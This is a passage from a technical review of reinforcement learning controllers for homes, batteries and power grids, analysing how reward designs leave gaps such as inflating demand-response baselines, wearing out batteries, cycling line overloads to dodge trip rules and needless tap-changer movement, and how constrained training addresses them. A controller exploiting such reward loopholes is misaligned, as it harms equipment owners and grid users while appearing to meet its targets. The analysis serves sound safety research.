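A controller can save money by waiting for a cheaper hour to charge a car, but the driver may leave before then. The cars in Hirth's simulation need about 5 kWh of home charging on an average day, which takes less than half an hour at 11 kW, so waiting is usually harmless. But charging one of their 60 kWh batteries from 20 to 80% takes more than three hours, and a driver who leaves unexpectedly at 4 a.m. may find the charging only half done. Hirth's optimizer was given every departure time and had to charge each car to 80% by then. A real controller has to estimate these times, and training it on a reward averaged over many ordinary nights does little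 to make it prepare for a rare early departure.

In simulations, controllers have left electric cars undercharged. Sanchez and Cai describe an earlier study in which constrained training met the charging requirement 10 to 100 times better than most of the controllers it was compared with, which included DQN and DDPG. The large shortfalls are consistent with a penalty for undercharging that was set too low, but some of those controllers may have learned badly.

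The risks described here for hot water tanks are inferred, not observed. A controller that delays heating until the price falls can run out of hot water on a morning when the family takes more showers than usual. It can also save energy by keeping the tank lukewarm, which encourages *Legionella* bacteria to grow. A reward based only on cost and cold showers would not penalize the controller for that risk.

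### Raising the baseline

Some schemes ask customers to cut their electricity use and pay them for using less than a baseline, an estimate of what they would have used without the request. If a scheme calculates the baseline from recent consumption, a controller can earn more by using extra power on the days that count towards it.

Suppose the baseline is the average use in the same hour on the last N days. Using one extra kWh in that hour every day costs N × p, where p is the electricity price, and raises the baseline by 1 kWh. If the scheme then calls M one-hour events and pays R for each kWh of reduction, the trick pays when

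M × R > N × p.

With ten baseline days, an electricity price of €0.20 per kWh and one event, inflating the baseline is profitable only if the payment exceeds €2 per kWh. A battery makes this much cheaper, because the controller can charge it in the baseline hour and use most of the energy later. If losses and price differences come to €0.03 per kWh, the payment only has to exceed €0.30 per kWh.

We also have only an argument that this shortcut could occur. The tariff experiments above could not reveal it, because their rewards charge for electricity used and pay nothing for reductions. It would also be hard to learn in Sanchez and Cai's training, because their episodes lasted one or two days and would end before a payment that arrives ten days after the waste.

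That obstacle disappears if the scheme adjusts the baseline using consumption just before an event. Precooling then both prepares the building and raises the baseline, so an auditor would struggle to tell how much of the precooling was done to increase the payment.

### Wearing out the battery

Batteries lose capacity as they charge and discharge. If the reward leaves this out, a controller will use the battery whenever the price difference covers the energy losses.

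For example, a battery that returns 90% of its energy and charges at 10 cents per kWh delivers electricity at 11.1 cents per kWh. Using it instead of buying electricity at 12 cents saves 0.9 cents. Hirth assumes that wear costs 2 cents per kWh discharged, which turns this saving into a loss of 1.1 cents. The bill would still show a saving, and the owner would pay for the wear years later, when the battery needs replacing early.

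Some designers charge their controllers for battery wear. *Physics-Informed Graph-Based Safe RL with Constraint-Specific Critics for Community Battery Coordination* (2026) sets the charge at 3 Australian cents per kWh. In Hirth's fixed-price simulations, higher wear costs made the new peaks smaller, so charging for wear can also help the grid.

The incentive is clear, but its effect on a learned policy is harder to establish. *Degradation-Aware Frequency Regulation of a Heterogeneous Battery Fleet via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares RL controllers that account for battery wear with two simple controllers that do not, so it does not isolate this effect. Doing so would require training the same RL algorithm with and without the wear term.

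A major competition also left battery wear out of its score. *CityLearn* (Vázquez-Canteli, Dey and colleagues, 2020) introduced an open simulator for comparing RL controllers across groups of buildings. *The CityLearn Challenge 2022* (Nweye, Nagy and colleagues, 2023) describes a contest using this simulator, in which teams controlled the batteries of 17 Californian homes. The organizers scored electricity cost, carbon emissions, ramping (how sharply demand changes from hour to hour) and load factor (average demand divided by peak demand). A team could therefore improve its ranking by using the batteries more heavily.

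### Charging for the neighborhood's peak

CityLearn was built to evaluate buildings as a group. According to *A Centralised Soft Actor Critic Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach* (2020), the 2020 contest scored a district of nine buildings on five equally weighted measures: total consumption, yearly peak, average daily peak, ramping and load factor.

A score for the group does not help if the training reward omits it. The example RL controller that Nweye and colleagues supplied in 2022 had the reward

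r = min(0, −E) × (T + O),

where E is the neighborhood's net consumption in an hour, T the electricity price and O the carbon intensity. When T and O stay the same, using 50 kWh in one hour costs exactly as much as using 10 kWh in each of five hours. The controller had no reason to avoid a peak, although load factor was part of the score.

To deal with this, the winners combined forecasts and an optimizer with RL. The second-placed team penalized large net consumption as a stand-in for the grid measures, because the final peak is unknown while the controller is acting. The third-placed team used no RL and instead solved a small optimization problem at every step, with terms for ramping and peaks. The results are therefore weak evidence that RL works well on its own.

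A more direct remedy is to charge for total load above a cap:

reward = −price × own energy − w × discomfort − λ × max(0, total load − cap).

In the example with 50 batteries and a cap of 169 kW, a home that moves its charging away from 3 a.m. pays 4 cents more and cuts the excess by 4 kWh. The move is worthwhile at any λ above 1 cent per kWh if the home's reward includes the whole charge on the excess. If the designer splits that charge equally among the 50 homes, the home that moves receives only a fiftieth of the benefit, so λ has to exceed 50 cents per kWh.

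Treating homes equally also ignores how easily each can shift its use. *Who Bears the Burden?* (2026) trained controllers for three CityLearn buildings under a shared cap and let the algorithm learn how much responsibility each should carry. In one matched run, the load above the cap fell from 25.4 to 23.8 kWh and the buildings' combined reward rose. Both loads above the cap were within the allowed 28.8 kWh, so the gain for the grid was small.

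Many methods coordinate homes by training their policies together, with a central network that evaluates all their actions. *Harnessing Implicit Cooperation* (2026) notes that every home must then share private information during training, such as its battery level and consumption patterns, which can reveal when people are asleep or away. Training each home's policy separately avoids sharing this data, but each policy then has to learn while the neighbors' behavior keeps changing, and may never become stable.

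The grid operator can avoid some of this by sending different signals to different homes, which reduced herding in *Modeling Coincident Peak Pricing in Electricity Markets*. Giving a third of the 50 homes their lowest price at 2 a.m., a third at 3 a.m. and a third at 4 a.m. would produce the even split in the table without collecting data from inside the homes. The operator would have to justify charging neighbors different prices for the same hour.

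A shared charge also depends on working meters and messages. Ruddick (2026), in *How to Effectively Manage the Energy in Residential Systems*, tested MPC and a learned decision tree on real equipment. Both did worse than in simulation, MPC because of unreliable live data and the decision tree because of unrepresentative training data. *CityLearn v3* (2026), which aims to make studies more realistic, gives the example of a day when a meter stops reporting and a battery command fails. If a home loses the neighborhood's signal but still receives the price, its controller will go back to charging in the cheapest hour.

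## What goes wrong when learned controllers operate a power grid?

A controller in a home affects the grid only through the electricity it draws, but researchers have also trained RL policies to operate the transmission grid itself, mainly to route power away from overloaded lines and to keep voltages within limits. The rewards for both tasks measure the grid's current state and mostly leave out whether it could withstand the next failure, even though preparing for that failure is a large part of an operator's job.

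### Rerouting power around an overloaded line

Suppose afternoon demand pushes one line to 104% of its limit. A topology policy might split a substation where four lines meet, leaving two lines on the first busbar and moving two to the second. Power can no longer cross between the two pairs there, so it has to take another route. The load on the overloaded line drops to, say, 93% of its limit, while the loads on some other lines rise. The simulator calculates the new flows, and the policy receives its reward.

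Even one substation offers many layouts. *RL2Grid* (Marchesini, Donnot and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark built with the grid operators RTE, 50Hertz and National Grid ESO, reports 55 possible actions at a substation with four lines, two generators and one load. The benchmark's largest network, with 118 substations, has more than 70,000. Most teams therefore give the policy a shortened list of actions and add hand-written rules. The usual rules are to leave the grid alone while every line is below a threshold, reconnect any line that is out, and restore the original layout once the danger has passed.

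### What the topology rewards leave out

*Design and implementation of an environment* (2021) describes an early reward for a toy grid with five lines. The reward is minus the sum of the squared loadings, so loadings of 83, 67, 45, 78 and 72% give −2.47. Adding up lines has the same weakness as averaging over rooms, because low loadings on some lines can offset an overload on another. In an invented example with one line at 110% and the other four at 50%, the reward would be −2.21, which is better than the score without an overload. The physics of the toy grid may not allow those loadings.

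Several later policies learned from a reward based on spare capacity. The formula that van der Sar and colleagues give for it simplifies to

reward = Σ (1 − min(1, loading)²).

Lines at 100% and 120% both add nothing to the sum, so the reward doesn't reflect how severe an overload is. A disconnected line carries no current, so it adds a full point. Disconnecting a small, busy line can therefore raise the reward. Suppose a small line at 90% runs beside a large one at 20%. Together they add 0.19 + 0.96 = 1.15. If disconnecting the small line raises the large one to 29%, the total becomes 1 + 0.92 = 1.92. The large line still has plenty of spare capacity, but a single fault on it would now break the connection.

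The incentive to leave lines disconnected follows from the formula, but there seems to be no documented case of a policy acting on it. The common rule that reconnects lines automatically would reconnect them anyway. Marchesini and colleagues remove the incentive by giving each disconnected line a fixed penalty.

Their reward also penalizes redispatch and energy lost in the lines, but not switching. They note that engineers disagree about how often a component can switch without wearing out. In their tests, successful policies tended to rearrange the grid actively. A waiting period after each action limits how fast policies can switch, but the reward does not discourage a large total number of switches.

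Customers get firmer protection because the simulation ends, and the policy receives no further reward, if any load loses its connection. This discourages the policy from cutting off a town to relieve a line. But the rule applies equally to a village and a capital city, so a policy trained under it cannot learn to cut off a small area to save the rest of the grid, as an operator may deliberately do in an emergency.

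### From 14 substations to 118

RTE's simulator, Grid2Op, supplies the network, the changing demand and generation, and the rules. It also balances generation with demand and controls the voltage, so topology policies do not have to learn to do either. RTE made the task in its competitions harder over time. The first competition used a predecessor of Grid2Op.

| Competition | Substations | Main additions |
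|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 14 | Topology control only |
| Spring 2020 | 36 | Planned maintenance |
| Summer 2020 | 36 and 118 | Redispatch, simulated attacks on lines, more renewable power |
| 2021 | 36 | Alarms that call for a human operator |
| 2022 and 2023 | 118 | 40% renewable power, batteries |

The scoring also changed between 2019 and 2022. In 2019 it added up the spare capacity of the lines and gave zero for breaking certain rules, according to *Learning to run a power network challenge for training topology controllers* (2019). By 2022 it depended mainly on how long a controller kept the grid running. *HUGO* (2024) explains that a controller scored 0 if it lasted as long as one that does nothing, and could score as low as −100 if it failed sooner. Reaching the maximum of 100 also required low energy losses and operating costs. Entrants could design their own training rewards, so the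 reward a policy learned from could differ from the competition score.

A search guided by a neural network won the 2022 contest, but the controllers in second and third place used no learning. The runners-up had also tried RL but got no better results with it.

### Fifteen minutes of overload

By default, Grid2Op disconnects a line if it stays above 100% for more than three steps (15 minutes) in a row, or immediately if it exceeds 150%. The line then stays out for at least ten steps. Marchesini and colleagues instead allow two overloaded steps, as does *Exploring grid topology reconfiguration using a simple deep reinforcement learning approach* (2020). The benchmark that Krame Kadurha and colleagues used sets the instant limit at 200%.

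A policy that earns reward only for survival has no reason to end an overload before the time runs out. It could also restart the clock. Suppose it lets a line run at 120% for three steps, brings it down to 90% for one step and then repeats the pattern. The line never trips. But heating rises with the square of the current, so on average the line heats up as much as it would at a steady loading of

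√((3 × 1.2² + 0.9²) / 4) ≈ 1.13,

or 113%. A real line might sag or suffer damage. The waiting period at each substation makes this pattern awkward, because the policy would have to alternate between substations. Real lines can often carry a little more than their normal limit for a short time, so a single brief overload is less worrying than a repeated one. Still, Marchesini and colleagues list the rule among the simulator's unrealistic features, because real operators try to prevent overheating at all costs.

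An experiment by Van der Sar and colleagues helps show whether policies rely on the rule. They trained PPO policies on the 14-substation network with six different rewards, including a constant one that rewards only survival. Without attacks, the policies trained with the constant reward left a line overloaded in 0.009% of steps, or less than one step a month, compared with 0.008% for the baseline reward. With attacks, the figures were 0.61% and 0.64%. Rewarding survival alone therefore did not noticeably increase overloads. This result is reassuring only for this small network, where a hand-written rule activated the policy as soon as a line's load passed 95%.

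*Managing power grids through topology actions* (2023) comes closest to documenting a loophole. In the 2020 competition, the waiting period for a disconnected line depended on whether the simulator or the controller had disconnected it, which the paper calls an imbalance in the game mechanics. If the wait is shorter after the controller disconnects a line, the controller gains by disconnecting an overloaded line just before the simulator would. One later entry disconnected lines that had been overloaded for several steps, with the stated aim of preventing permanent damage. When van der Sar and colleagues tested such a rule, trained policies triggered it about once in a hundred episodes under attack, and it made no clear difference to survival. The clearest exploit on Grid2Op is still the one Krame Kadurha and colleagues built by hand, which keeps lines disconnected to prevent simulated attacks.

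### Waiting until a line is almost full

The survival score also rewards a habit that operators would question. Van der Sar and colleagues varied the loading at which the policy may start to act. The table shows the share of month-long episodes completed when there were no attacks, and the average share of the month survived by policies trained and tested with attacks.

| Policy acts once a line passes | Months completed, no attacks | Share of month survived, with attacks |
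|---|---|---|
| 80% | 13.0% | 1.7% |
| 90% | 46.6% | 3.7% |
| 95% | 78.6% | 5.7% |
| 99% | 92.6% | 7.0% |

Acting later worked better, even under attack, when an early response might seem more useful. Policies with a high threshold also took fewer pointless actions. Intervening less probably helped because these policies often made things worse when they intervened.

On a real grid, waiting until 99% would conflict with N-1 security. If two identical parallel lines are each loaded to 98% and one fails, the other jumps to 196%. Each would have to stay below 50% for the remaining line to avoid overload. In a grid with more routes, the failed line's flow spreads out and the limit is less strict, but a line at 98% can take almost none of that flow.

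The simulator's basic rules do not check this. The attacks test some failures, but Marchesini and colleagues argue that a benchmark should either try every single failure or use an adversary tailored to the controller. People chose the thresholds in this experiment, so the policies did not discover a shortcut. But picking the threshold by survival score selects the one that leaves the least margin.

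### A week on a large network

Policies that nearly always succeed on 14 substations still fail early on 118. Dogoulis and Cordy (2026), in *Risk Informed Reinforcement Learning with Gibbs Priors for Topology Control*, tried to improve this by adding knowledge of the grid's physics. They first trained a neural network on simulated outcomes to predict the highest line loading five minutes after each possible action. When the grid is in danger, the program keeps up to 512 allowed actions with the lowest predicted loading. The policy then chooses among them using

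score = policy's own score − (β/τ) × predicted loading,

where β and τ set how much the prediction counts.

The table shows how many five-minute steps the controllers survived on average over five test weeks of 2,017 steps each.

| Substations | Standard PPO | PPO with predicted loading | Strongest comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1,679 | 2,017 | 2,017 (search that simulates each action) |
| 36 | 1,391 | 1,774 | The same search, with 6% more reward |
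| 118 | 113 | 435 | 718 (version of the 2023 competition winner) |

On the largest network, the new method lasted about 36 hours, nearly four times as long as standard PPO. The competition winner, limited to topology actions, lasted 60 hours. Simulated attacks on that network could disconnect up to three lines in a step. The benchmark allows three substation changes per step, one in each area, but the new method made only one at a time, which probably explains part of the gap between it and the winner. There were only five test weeks, so one bad week can shift an average considerably.

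The prediction is a sensible guide to overloads, but it covers only the next step and does not account for further failures. Dogoulis and Cordy report reward, survival and computing time, but not how often the policy switched equipment or whether the grid was N-1 secure while it survived.

Marchesini and colleagues also found that controllers did worse on larger grids, in simulations lasting a month. On a grid with 14 substations, PPO alone kept the grid running for 74% of the month, and for 99% when a rule made it do nothing while all lines were below 95% of capacity. On a grid with 118 substations, maintenance, attacks and batteries, PPO alone lasted 4% of the month. With a rule that restored the original layout after each problem, it lasted 28%, or about eight days. These policies chose from only 50 actions and trained for at most 48 hours, so longer training might help. A version trained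 with a limit on overloads did worse even on 14 substations.

Most of these blackouts are errors rather than shortcuts, because a blackout ends the policy's reward. They also show that learned topology control is far from working unaided on a large network. A hand-designed controller by Krame Kadurha and colleagues, which could also redispatch generators, completed 92% of its test scenarios on a network with the same number of lines.

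### Keeping the voltage in range

Voltage tends to fall when lines are heavily loaded and rise when they are lightly loaded. Operators correct the voltage mainly with reactive power, the part of an alternating current's flow that sustains electric and magnetic fields without delivering energy. Generators can supply or absorb reactive power, and capacitors supply it in fixed blocks. Some transformers have tap changers, mechanical switches that change the voltage by using more or fewer turns of the winding.

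Suppose a line fails and the voltage at one town drops to 93% of its nominal value. A voltage policy reads the voltage at every bus (a junction in the network). It can raise the setpoints of nearby generators, switch in a capacitor or change a transformer's tap setting. Its reward depends on the resulting voltages.

The best-known example is Grid Mind, which *Autonomous Voltage Control for Grid Operation Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) introduced on a simulated 14-bus network. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Electric Transmission Voltage Control* (Thayer and Overbye, 2020) describes the details and repeats the experiment. Its policy chose one of five voltage setpoints for each of five generators, which gives 3,125 combinations. The policy earned 100 points if every voltage was between 0.95 and 1.05, lost 50 if any was moderately outside that range, and lost 100 if any was far outside.

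With every line in service, the repeated version succeeded in all 5,000 tests, but it used only two of the 3,125 combinations. The task was easy because three generators always started above the upper limit and demand never rose enough to make the voltage too low, so one of two fixed settings always worked. Using them was not an error, but a perfect score on this test is little evidence that the policy can handle a changing grid.

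When Thayer and Overbye also took one line out of service in each test, the policy's success rate fell to 83.8%. If the first action failed, the policy sometimes repeated it or cycled through the same sequence of actions until the test ended. This repetition brought no reward, so it was an error. Thayer and Overbye then changed the algorithm to discourage it, and concluded that RL needs more work before it consistently outperforms conventional methods.

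The Grid Mind reward also omits reactive power reserves. Thayer and Overbye define the task as keeping voltages in range while leaving enough reactive power for emergencies, but the reward depends only on the voltages. Two sets of setpoints can both earn 100 points even if one leaves a generator with no reactive power to spare. When the next line fails, that generator cannot help hold the voltage up.

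### Seventeen tap changers

Tap changers wear with use. *Implementing Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Grid Voltage Control in Real-World Power Systems* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports tests on a network with 200 buses and 17 tap changers. One policy, trained with no reward for leaving equipment alone, moved all 17 tap changers in 2,605 of 10,000 tests and never moved fewer than 14.

The team then added a bonus, ε, for each tap changer that did not move. The table gives the average number moved per test, calculated from the team's counts.

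| Bonus ε | Policy 1 | Policy 2 | Policy 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16.2 | 16.0 | 15.2 |
| 2 | 10.6 | 12.1 | 14.4 |
| 3 | under 6 | 11.0 | 10.2 |

The entry "under 6" is an estimate. The published counts cover only 6,133 tests, and the estimate assumes that the policy moved fewer than five tap changers in the other tests.

The extra movement was unnecessary, since the policies with the bonus did the same job with much less of it. The original policies gained nothing by moving the taps, because their reward did not depend on how much the taps moved. The reward lacked a requirement to limit movement, and this omission wears out equipment as a deliberate trade-off would.

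A bonus can also create a shortcut if it is too large. The policy receives it whether or not the voltages are in range. If fixing a violation requires moving k tap changers, the fix raises that step's reward only when

Rp + Rn > ε × k,

where Rp is the reward for good voltages and Rn the penalty for bad ones. With Grid Mind's values of 100 and 50, moving all 17 remains worthwhile until ε reaches about 8.8. Above that, the policy would do better to leave the voltages out of range. Shi and colleagues say that voltage control remained reliable with the bonus, but their table counts only tap movements, so it does not show whether violations became more common.

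They also tried subtracting energy losses from the reward. For a given amount of power, a higher voltage means a lower current, and raising the voltage from 1.00 to 1.05 cuts the losses in a line by about 9%. This reward therefore favors keeping voltages near the upper limit, much as a cooling controller keeps rooms near the warm edge of the comfort band. The team reports lower losses but not where in the range the voltages settled.

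The most realistic test in the study used a model of the New England grid, reduced from about 21,000 buses to 1,200. The policy corrected the voltages in a single action in all 5,000 tests, which involved ten combinations of line failures that it had not trained on. This is good evidence that the policy can respond after a failure, at least in simulation, but the tests did not measure whether it left enough reserves beforehand.

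### What has run on real grids

Grid Mind has come closest to live operation. *On Training Effective Reinforcement Learning Agents for Real-time Power Grid Operation* describes its prototype in the control centre of the Jiangsu Electric Power Company in China. The prototype used soft actor-critic (SAC), a reinforcement learning algorithm, and exchanged data with the centre's energy management system every five minutes. Its policy could propose a correction for voltages and losses in less than 20 milliseconds.

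The paper's abstract does not specify whether these corrections went straight to the equipment or to a human operator. *Deep-Reinforcement-Learning-Based Autonomous Voltage Control for Power Grid Operations* presents Grid Mind as a platform whose strategies support operators, which suggests that it advised them. The evidence of its performance in Jiangsu comes from calculations on snapshots of the real grid. This is stronger evidence than a test on a made-up network, but it does not show the results of carrying out the actions.

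Some of the same researchers (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2020) analysed RL for voltage control and then, to resolve problems they had observed, proposed training a network without RL to imitate effective actions. *Multi-Stage Transmission Line Flow Control Using Centralized and Decentralized Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Shang, Yang and colleagues, 2021) tested RL for relieving overloaded lines in the neighbouring province of Zhejiang, using the grid company's planning cases and not live operation.

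European grid operators have concentrated on tools that advise human staff. GridOptions, the control-room tool mentioned earlier, comes from the Dutch-German operator TenneT and uses AI, though not necessarily RL. RTE has done more than any other operator to promote RL for topology control, yet Marchesini and colleagues, who include RTE staff, write that human operators still change the topology manually, relying on what has worked before. AI4REALNET, a European research project on AI for electricity, rail and air traffic networks, studies RL alongside other methods. Its grid work uses Grid2Op, so it adds to the evidence from simulation.

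*AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* (Larson, 2026) reports that the US Department of Energy's Genesis Mission is funding AI tools to manage grid operations, speed up studies of new grid connections and support operators in real time. Supporting operators means giving them advice, but managing operations could eventually involve more than advice. None of these purposes requires RL, so the programme is not yet evidence for or against RL.

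There is therefore no well-documented case of an RL policy switching lines or setting voltages on a transmission grid without human approval.

### Failures that are rare, fast and shared

A badly run transmission grid can look normal for years, until a line fails when the grid can't handle the loss. Bad control is easier to detect in a building, where small failures such as a cold room are common enough to count.

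A short trial without a blackout is even weaker evidence of safety than a short trial without violations in a data centre. A controller would have to run for 30 years without causing a blackout to show with 95% confidence that it causes fewer than one every ten years.

Failures can also develop faster on a grid than in a building. A room usually takes hours to become dangerously cold, which leaves time for someone to notice and switch the controller off. An overloaded line may trip within minutes, and its flow moves to the other lines at once, so an operator who spots a bad action may be too late to reverse it.

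Trials are also harder to arrange on a power grid than in buildings. A mistake in the chiller-plant trials would have affected only the buildings on that plant, whereas a mistake on the transmission grid can cut off everyone connected to it, including people who never agreed to a test. Grid operators therefore have good reason to start with simulations, recorded data and controllers that only advise human operators.

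Security against the next failure is easier to check on a grid than in a building, because an engineer can remove each line in turn from a model of the grid and calculate the new flows. For the network of 186 lines, that takes 186 calculations per step. A study could then report how often a policy left the grid one fault away from an overload, alongside how long the policy survived. Van der Sar, Marchesini, Dogoulis and their colleagues report survival without this count, so readers cannot tell whether a policy survived because it kept the grid secure or because the dangerous fault never happened.

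## Can limits be built into the training?

A designer who adds a weighted penalty for discomfort to the reward has to guess the weight, and the right weight differs from one building to the next. In constrained training, the designer instead states how much violation is acceptable, and the training algorithm searches for the weight that keeps the policy within that limit.

The usual formulation is the constrained Markov decision process. A Markov decision process is the mathematical model behind most RL, in which the next state depends only on the present state and the action. The constrained version gives each step a second score, the cost c, which measures violation. Training then looks for the policy with the highest expected total reward among those that satisfy

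E[c₀ + γ′c₁ + γ′²c₂ + …] ≤ d.

In a heated house, r is minus the energy used, c is the number of degrees outside the comfort band, and d is the limit. The discount factor for violations, γ′, can differ from the one for rewards.

### A limit on an average

The E stands for an average over many runs, so the limit allows violations in individual steps and even in individual runs. If the limit is 10 K h per fortnight, a policy with 10 K h of violations every fortnight meets it, and so does one with none for nine fortnights and 100 K h in the tenth.

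The limit also leaves violations unpenalized until they total d, whereas a weighted penalty reduces the controller's reward for every Kelvin-hour of violation. A policy that minimizes energy under the limit will therefore use the whole allowance, and will use it when heating takes the most energy, probably on the coldest night of the year.

This matters even more on a grid, where one long overload can trip a line regardless of the monthly average. Marchesini and colleagues write that limits that apply at every instant better describe the safety requirements of power systems, but that limits on a running total are often easier to fit into existing training methods. In practice, ease of training often determines which kind of limit is used, though it is a poor reason to accept a weaker requirement.

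### How training finds the price

Most constrained learners use the Lagrangian method. Write J_r for the expected total reward and J_c for the expected total violation, and combine them as

L = J_r − λ(J_c − d), with λ ≥ 0.

The number λ is called the multiplier. Suppose an opponent picks λ to make L as low as possible. If the policy stays within the limit, J_c − d is zero or negative, and the lowest L the opponent can reach is J_r, at λ = 0. If the policy breaks the limit, the opponent can lower L without bound by raising λ. The policy that does best against this opponent is therefore the one with the highest reward among those that stay within the limit.

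Training alternates between the two sides. First it improves the policy at the current λ. Then it moves λ in the direction that lowers L. The slope of L with respect to λ is −(J_c − d), so the update is

λ ← λ + η(J_c − d),

where η is a small step size. A second neural network estimates J_c, and the program keeps λ between zero and a cap.

While λ is fixed, the term λd is constant, so the policy learns from a weighted penalty with w = λ. The update raises λ while the policy exceeds the limit and lowers it while the policy is below the limit.

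The weighted controllers in the Brussels house suggest roughly what value the multiplier would reach. A weight of 0.375 left roughly 95 K h of discomfort per fortnight, and a weight of 2 left 13 or 14. With a limit equivalent to 50 K h, the multiplier would rise past 0.375 and settle somewhere below 2. If the weather were so mild that the unheated house stayed within the limit, the multiplier would fall to zero.

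### The Brussels house with a limit of zero

Liebeskind and colleagues also trained Lagrangian versions of SAC and DDPG, with d = 0 and the multiplier capped at 100. The table compares them with the weighted versions and with the MPC controller that treated the comfort band as a strict limit. All figures are averages over the same two-week tests.

| Controller | Energy (kWh per m²) | Discomfort (K h) |
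|---|---|---|
| Conventional | 2.50 | 59.1 |
| MPC, strict limit | 2.30 | 4.3 |
| SAC, weight 2 | 2.11 | 13.1 |
| SAC, Lagrangian | 2.81 | 7.5 |
| SAC, weight 100 | 3.10 | 3.8 |
| DDPG, weight 2 | 2.13 | 14.3 |
| DDPG, Lagrangian | 2.76 | 12.7 |
| DDPG, weight 100 | 2.83 | 5.2 |

The two Lagrangian learners used 33% and 30% more energy than the same algorithms with a weight of 2. They also used more than the conventional controller, but neither kept the house within the band.

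The update rule explains the energy use. Violation is never negative, so with d = 0 the term J_c − d is never negative either, and the multiplier can never fall. It would have stopped rising if a policy had removed all violation, but some discomfort in this house is unavoidable. In all ten runs the multiplier reached the cap of 100 that the team had chosen. The learners then trained at that weight, which is fifty times the highest of the twelve weights in the main comparison. At a weight of 100, one Kelvin-hour of violation counts as much as 400 kWh of electricity. For comparison, the Lagrangian SAC controller used about 540 kWh to heat the whole house for two weeks.

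The avoidable part of the remaining discomfort is harder to explain, because plain DDPG with a fixed weight of 100 left less than half as much discomfort as its Lagrangian version. The way the team chose training settings may have contributed. For the weighted learners, they kept the settings with the best weighted score. For the constrained learners, they kept those with the lowest energy use among settings that caused no more discomfort than the conventional controller. With a weight of 100, the first rule favors settings that remove nearly all discomfort, while the second gives no credit for reducing discomfort below 59 K h. Discomfort also varied considerably between random starts, with a standard deviation of about half the average.

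### What a positive limit would change

With d above zero, the multiplier could settle at a finite value instead of rising to its cap. Liebeskind and colleagues point out that this would change the specification, replacing a requirement at every step with a limit on the total. That seems more realistic for a house that cannot meet the requirement at every step anyway.

But the d in the formula is a discounted sum of violations rather than a total in Kelvin-hours. The team discounted violations by 0.99 per 15-minute step, so the sum covers roughly the next 100 steps, or 25 hours. If discomfort is spread evenly, 50 K h in a fortnight is an average of 0.15 degrees outside the band, which gives a discounted sum of about 15. At the end of training, the Lagrangian SAC learner's estimate of that sum was between 15.5 and 20.1, which corresponds to 52 to 68 K h per fortnight. In the tests, its policies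 left 7.5 K h of discomfort.

These conversions are rough, and the team did not make them. The training runs also differed from the tests, and SAC takes partly random actions while it learns, so the two figures may differ. Still, with d = 15 the multiplier might well have climbed to the cap again, because the update uses the estimate rather than the discomfort the finished policy causes. A designer who sets a limit should compare it with test results.

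Sanchez and Cai varied the limit d in their simulated office, which had a daytime price peak. They used constrained policy optimization, which has no running multiplier. At each update, it looks for the best small policy change that keeps the predicted violation within d. If it finds none, it makes a change to reduce the violation, regardless of the electricity bill.

Limits from 0 to 5 were tested, with ten random starts each. At zero, training became unstable because the algorithm kept correcting for comfort and the bill did not improve. A limit of 0.1 avoided this and worked about as well as the main setting. Even at 5, the controller allowed much less discomfort than weighted controllers with similar costs. The result was therefore far less sensitive to the limit than weighted training usually is to the weight.

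A matching test covered ten values of the weight between 0.1 and 1. At weights up to 0.4, ordinary PPO saved more money than the constrained learner but left at least 7.5 K h of discomfort over a month. The constrained learner left about 1 K h, and ordinary PPO did no better at any weight in that range.

A much higher penalty weight also kept the office comfortable. At a weight of 10, PPO left only about 0.1 K h of discomfort and saved 8% of the cost, compared with 12% for the constrained learner. On this evidence, constrained training saved a few more percentage points at a similar level of comfort. Sanchez and Cai report savings of 16% for constrained training with a linear policy, but this is less informative because they did not train a linear policy with a weighted penalty, so both the policy type and the training method differ in the comparison.

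### Raising the price before the limit

The Lagrangian multiplier starts to rise only after the policy has broken the limit, which is awkward if the training takes place on a real plant. Barrier methods raise the price beforehand. They add a term to the objective,

J_r + η log(d − J_c),

which falls without end as the violation approaches the limit. The slope of this term works as a price on violation, and it equals η divided by the remaining room, d − J_c. With η = 1, the price is 0.1 when the policy has 10 units of room, 1 when it has one unit, and 10 when it has a tenth of a unit.

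*A safe exploration approach to constrained Markov decision processes* (2023) applies this method to learning that must stay within its limits throughout. Training starts from a policy that already meets the limits and improves it from there. The paper shows that the policies where training settles are close to the best ones allowed. It identifies step size as the main difficulty, because a step that is too long can jump over the barrier and very short steps make training slow. In a building, the conventional controller would be a natural starting point if it meets the limits. In the Brussels house with d = 0, no starting point would have existed.

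Zhang, Frison and colleagues (2024), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Heat Pump Control*, combined SAC with a smoothed barrier whose penalty stays finite at the limit, so training can also begin outside the limit. This makes the method easier to use but removes the infinite penalty that was meant to keep the policy within the limit. They tested it in I4B, a building simulator they wrote for the purpose, so the study provides little evidence about learning on a real heat pump.

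On grids, the same idea is called interior-point policy optimization. In *LLM-Guided Safe Reinforcement Learning for Energy System Topology Reconfiguration*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) describe an earlier study that used it to relieve overloaded lines before a failure, through a combination of redispatching generators, switching lines and splitting busbars. They credit the method with keeping exploration within operating limits, but consider constrained formulations hard to apply to topology control. One reason is that opening a line can move the grid from well inside its limits to well outside them in one step, whereas a small change to a water temperature has a small effect. A barrier gives little warning of such a jump.

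### Bad fortnights and unfamiliar actions

Some methods limit the worst outcomes instead of the average. A common measure is the average violation over the worst 5% of runs. Suppose 95 out of 100 two-week runs have 2 K h of discomfort each and the other five have 200 K h each. The policy meets a limit of 12 K h on the overall average, which is 11.9 K h, but not on the average over the worst 5%, which is 200 K h.

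Liebeskind and colleagues mention a method of this kind, worst-case soft actor-critic, but did not test it on the house. It would come closer to what a facility manager means by a limit. However, a learner has few examples of the worst 5% of runs and none of weather missing from its training data, so its estimate is least reliable in the cases the limit most needs to cover.

Pessimistic learning addresses a different risk, that a controller trained on old records will overestimate the value of actions missing from them. Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Experimental evaluation of offline reinforcement learning for HVAC control in buildings*, compared ordinary and pessimistic learning methods in a simulated mixed-use building and a data centre. One pessimistic method, conservative Q-learning, lowers the estimated value of actions that the new policy is likely to choose and raises the value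 of those in the records, so the policy departs from recorded behavior only when the data strongly support doing so.

The team prepared two sets of records. One came from a SAC controller that was still learning and had tried a wide range of actions. The other came from a fully trained controller, which made few mistakes and so showed little variety. All the methods eventually did well on the first set. Ordinary SAC and TD3 did much worse on the second, while the pessimistic methods still worked. This matters because the log of a well-run building resembles the second set.

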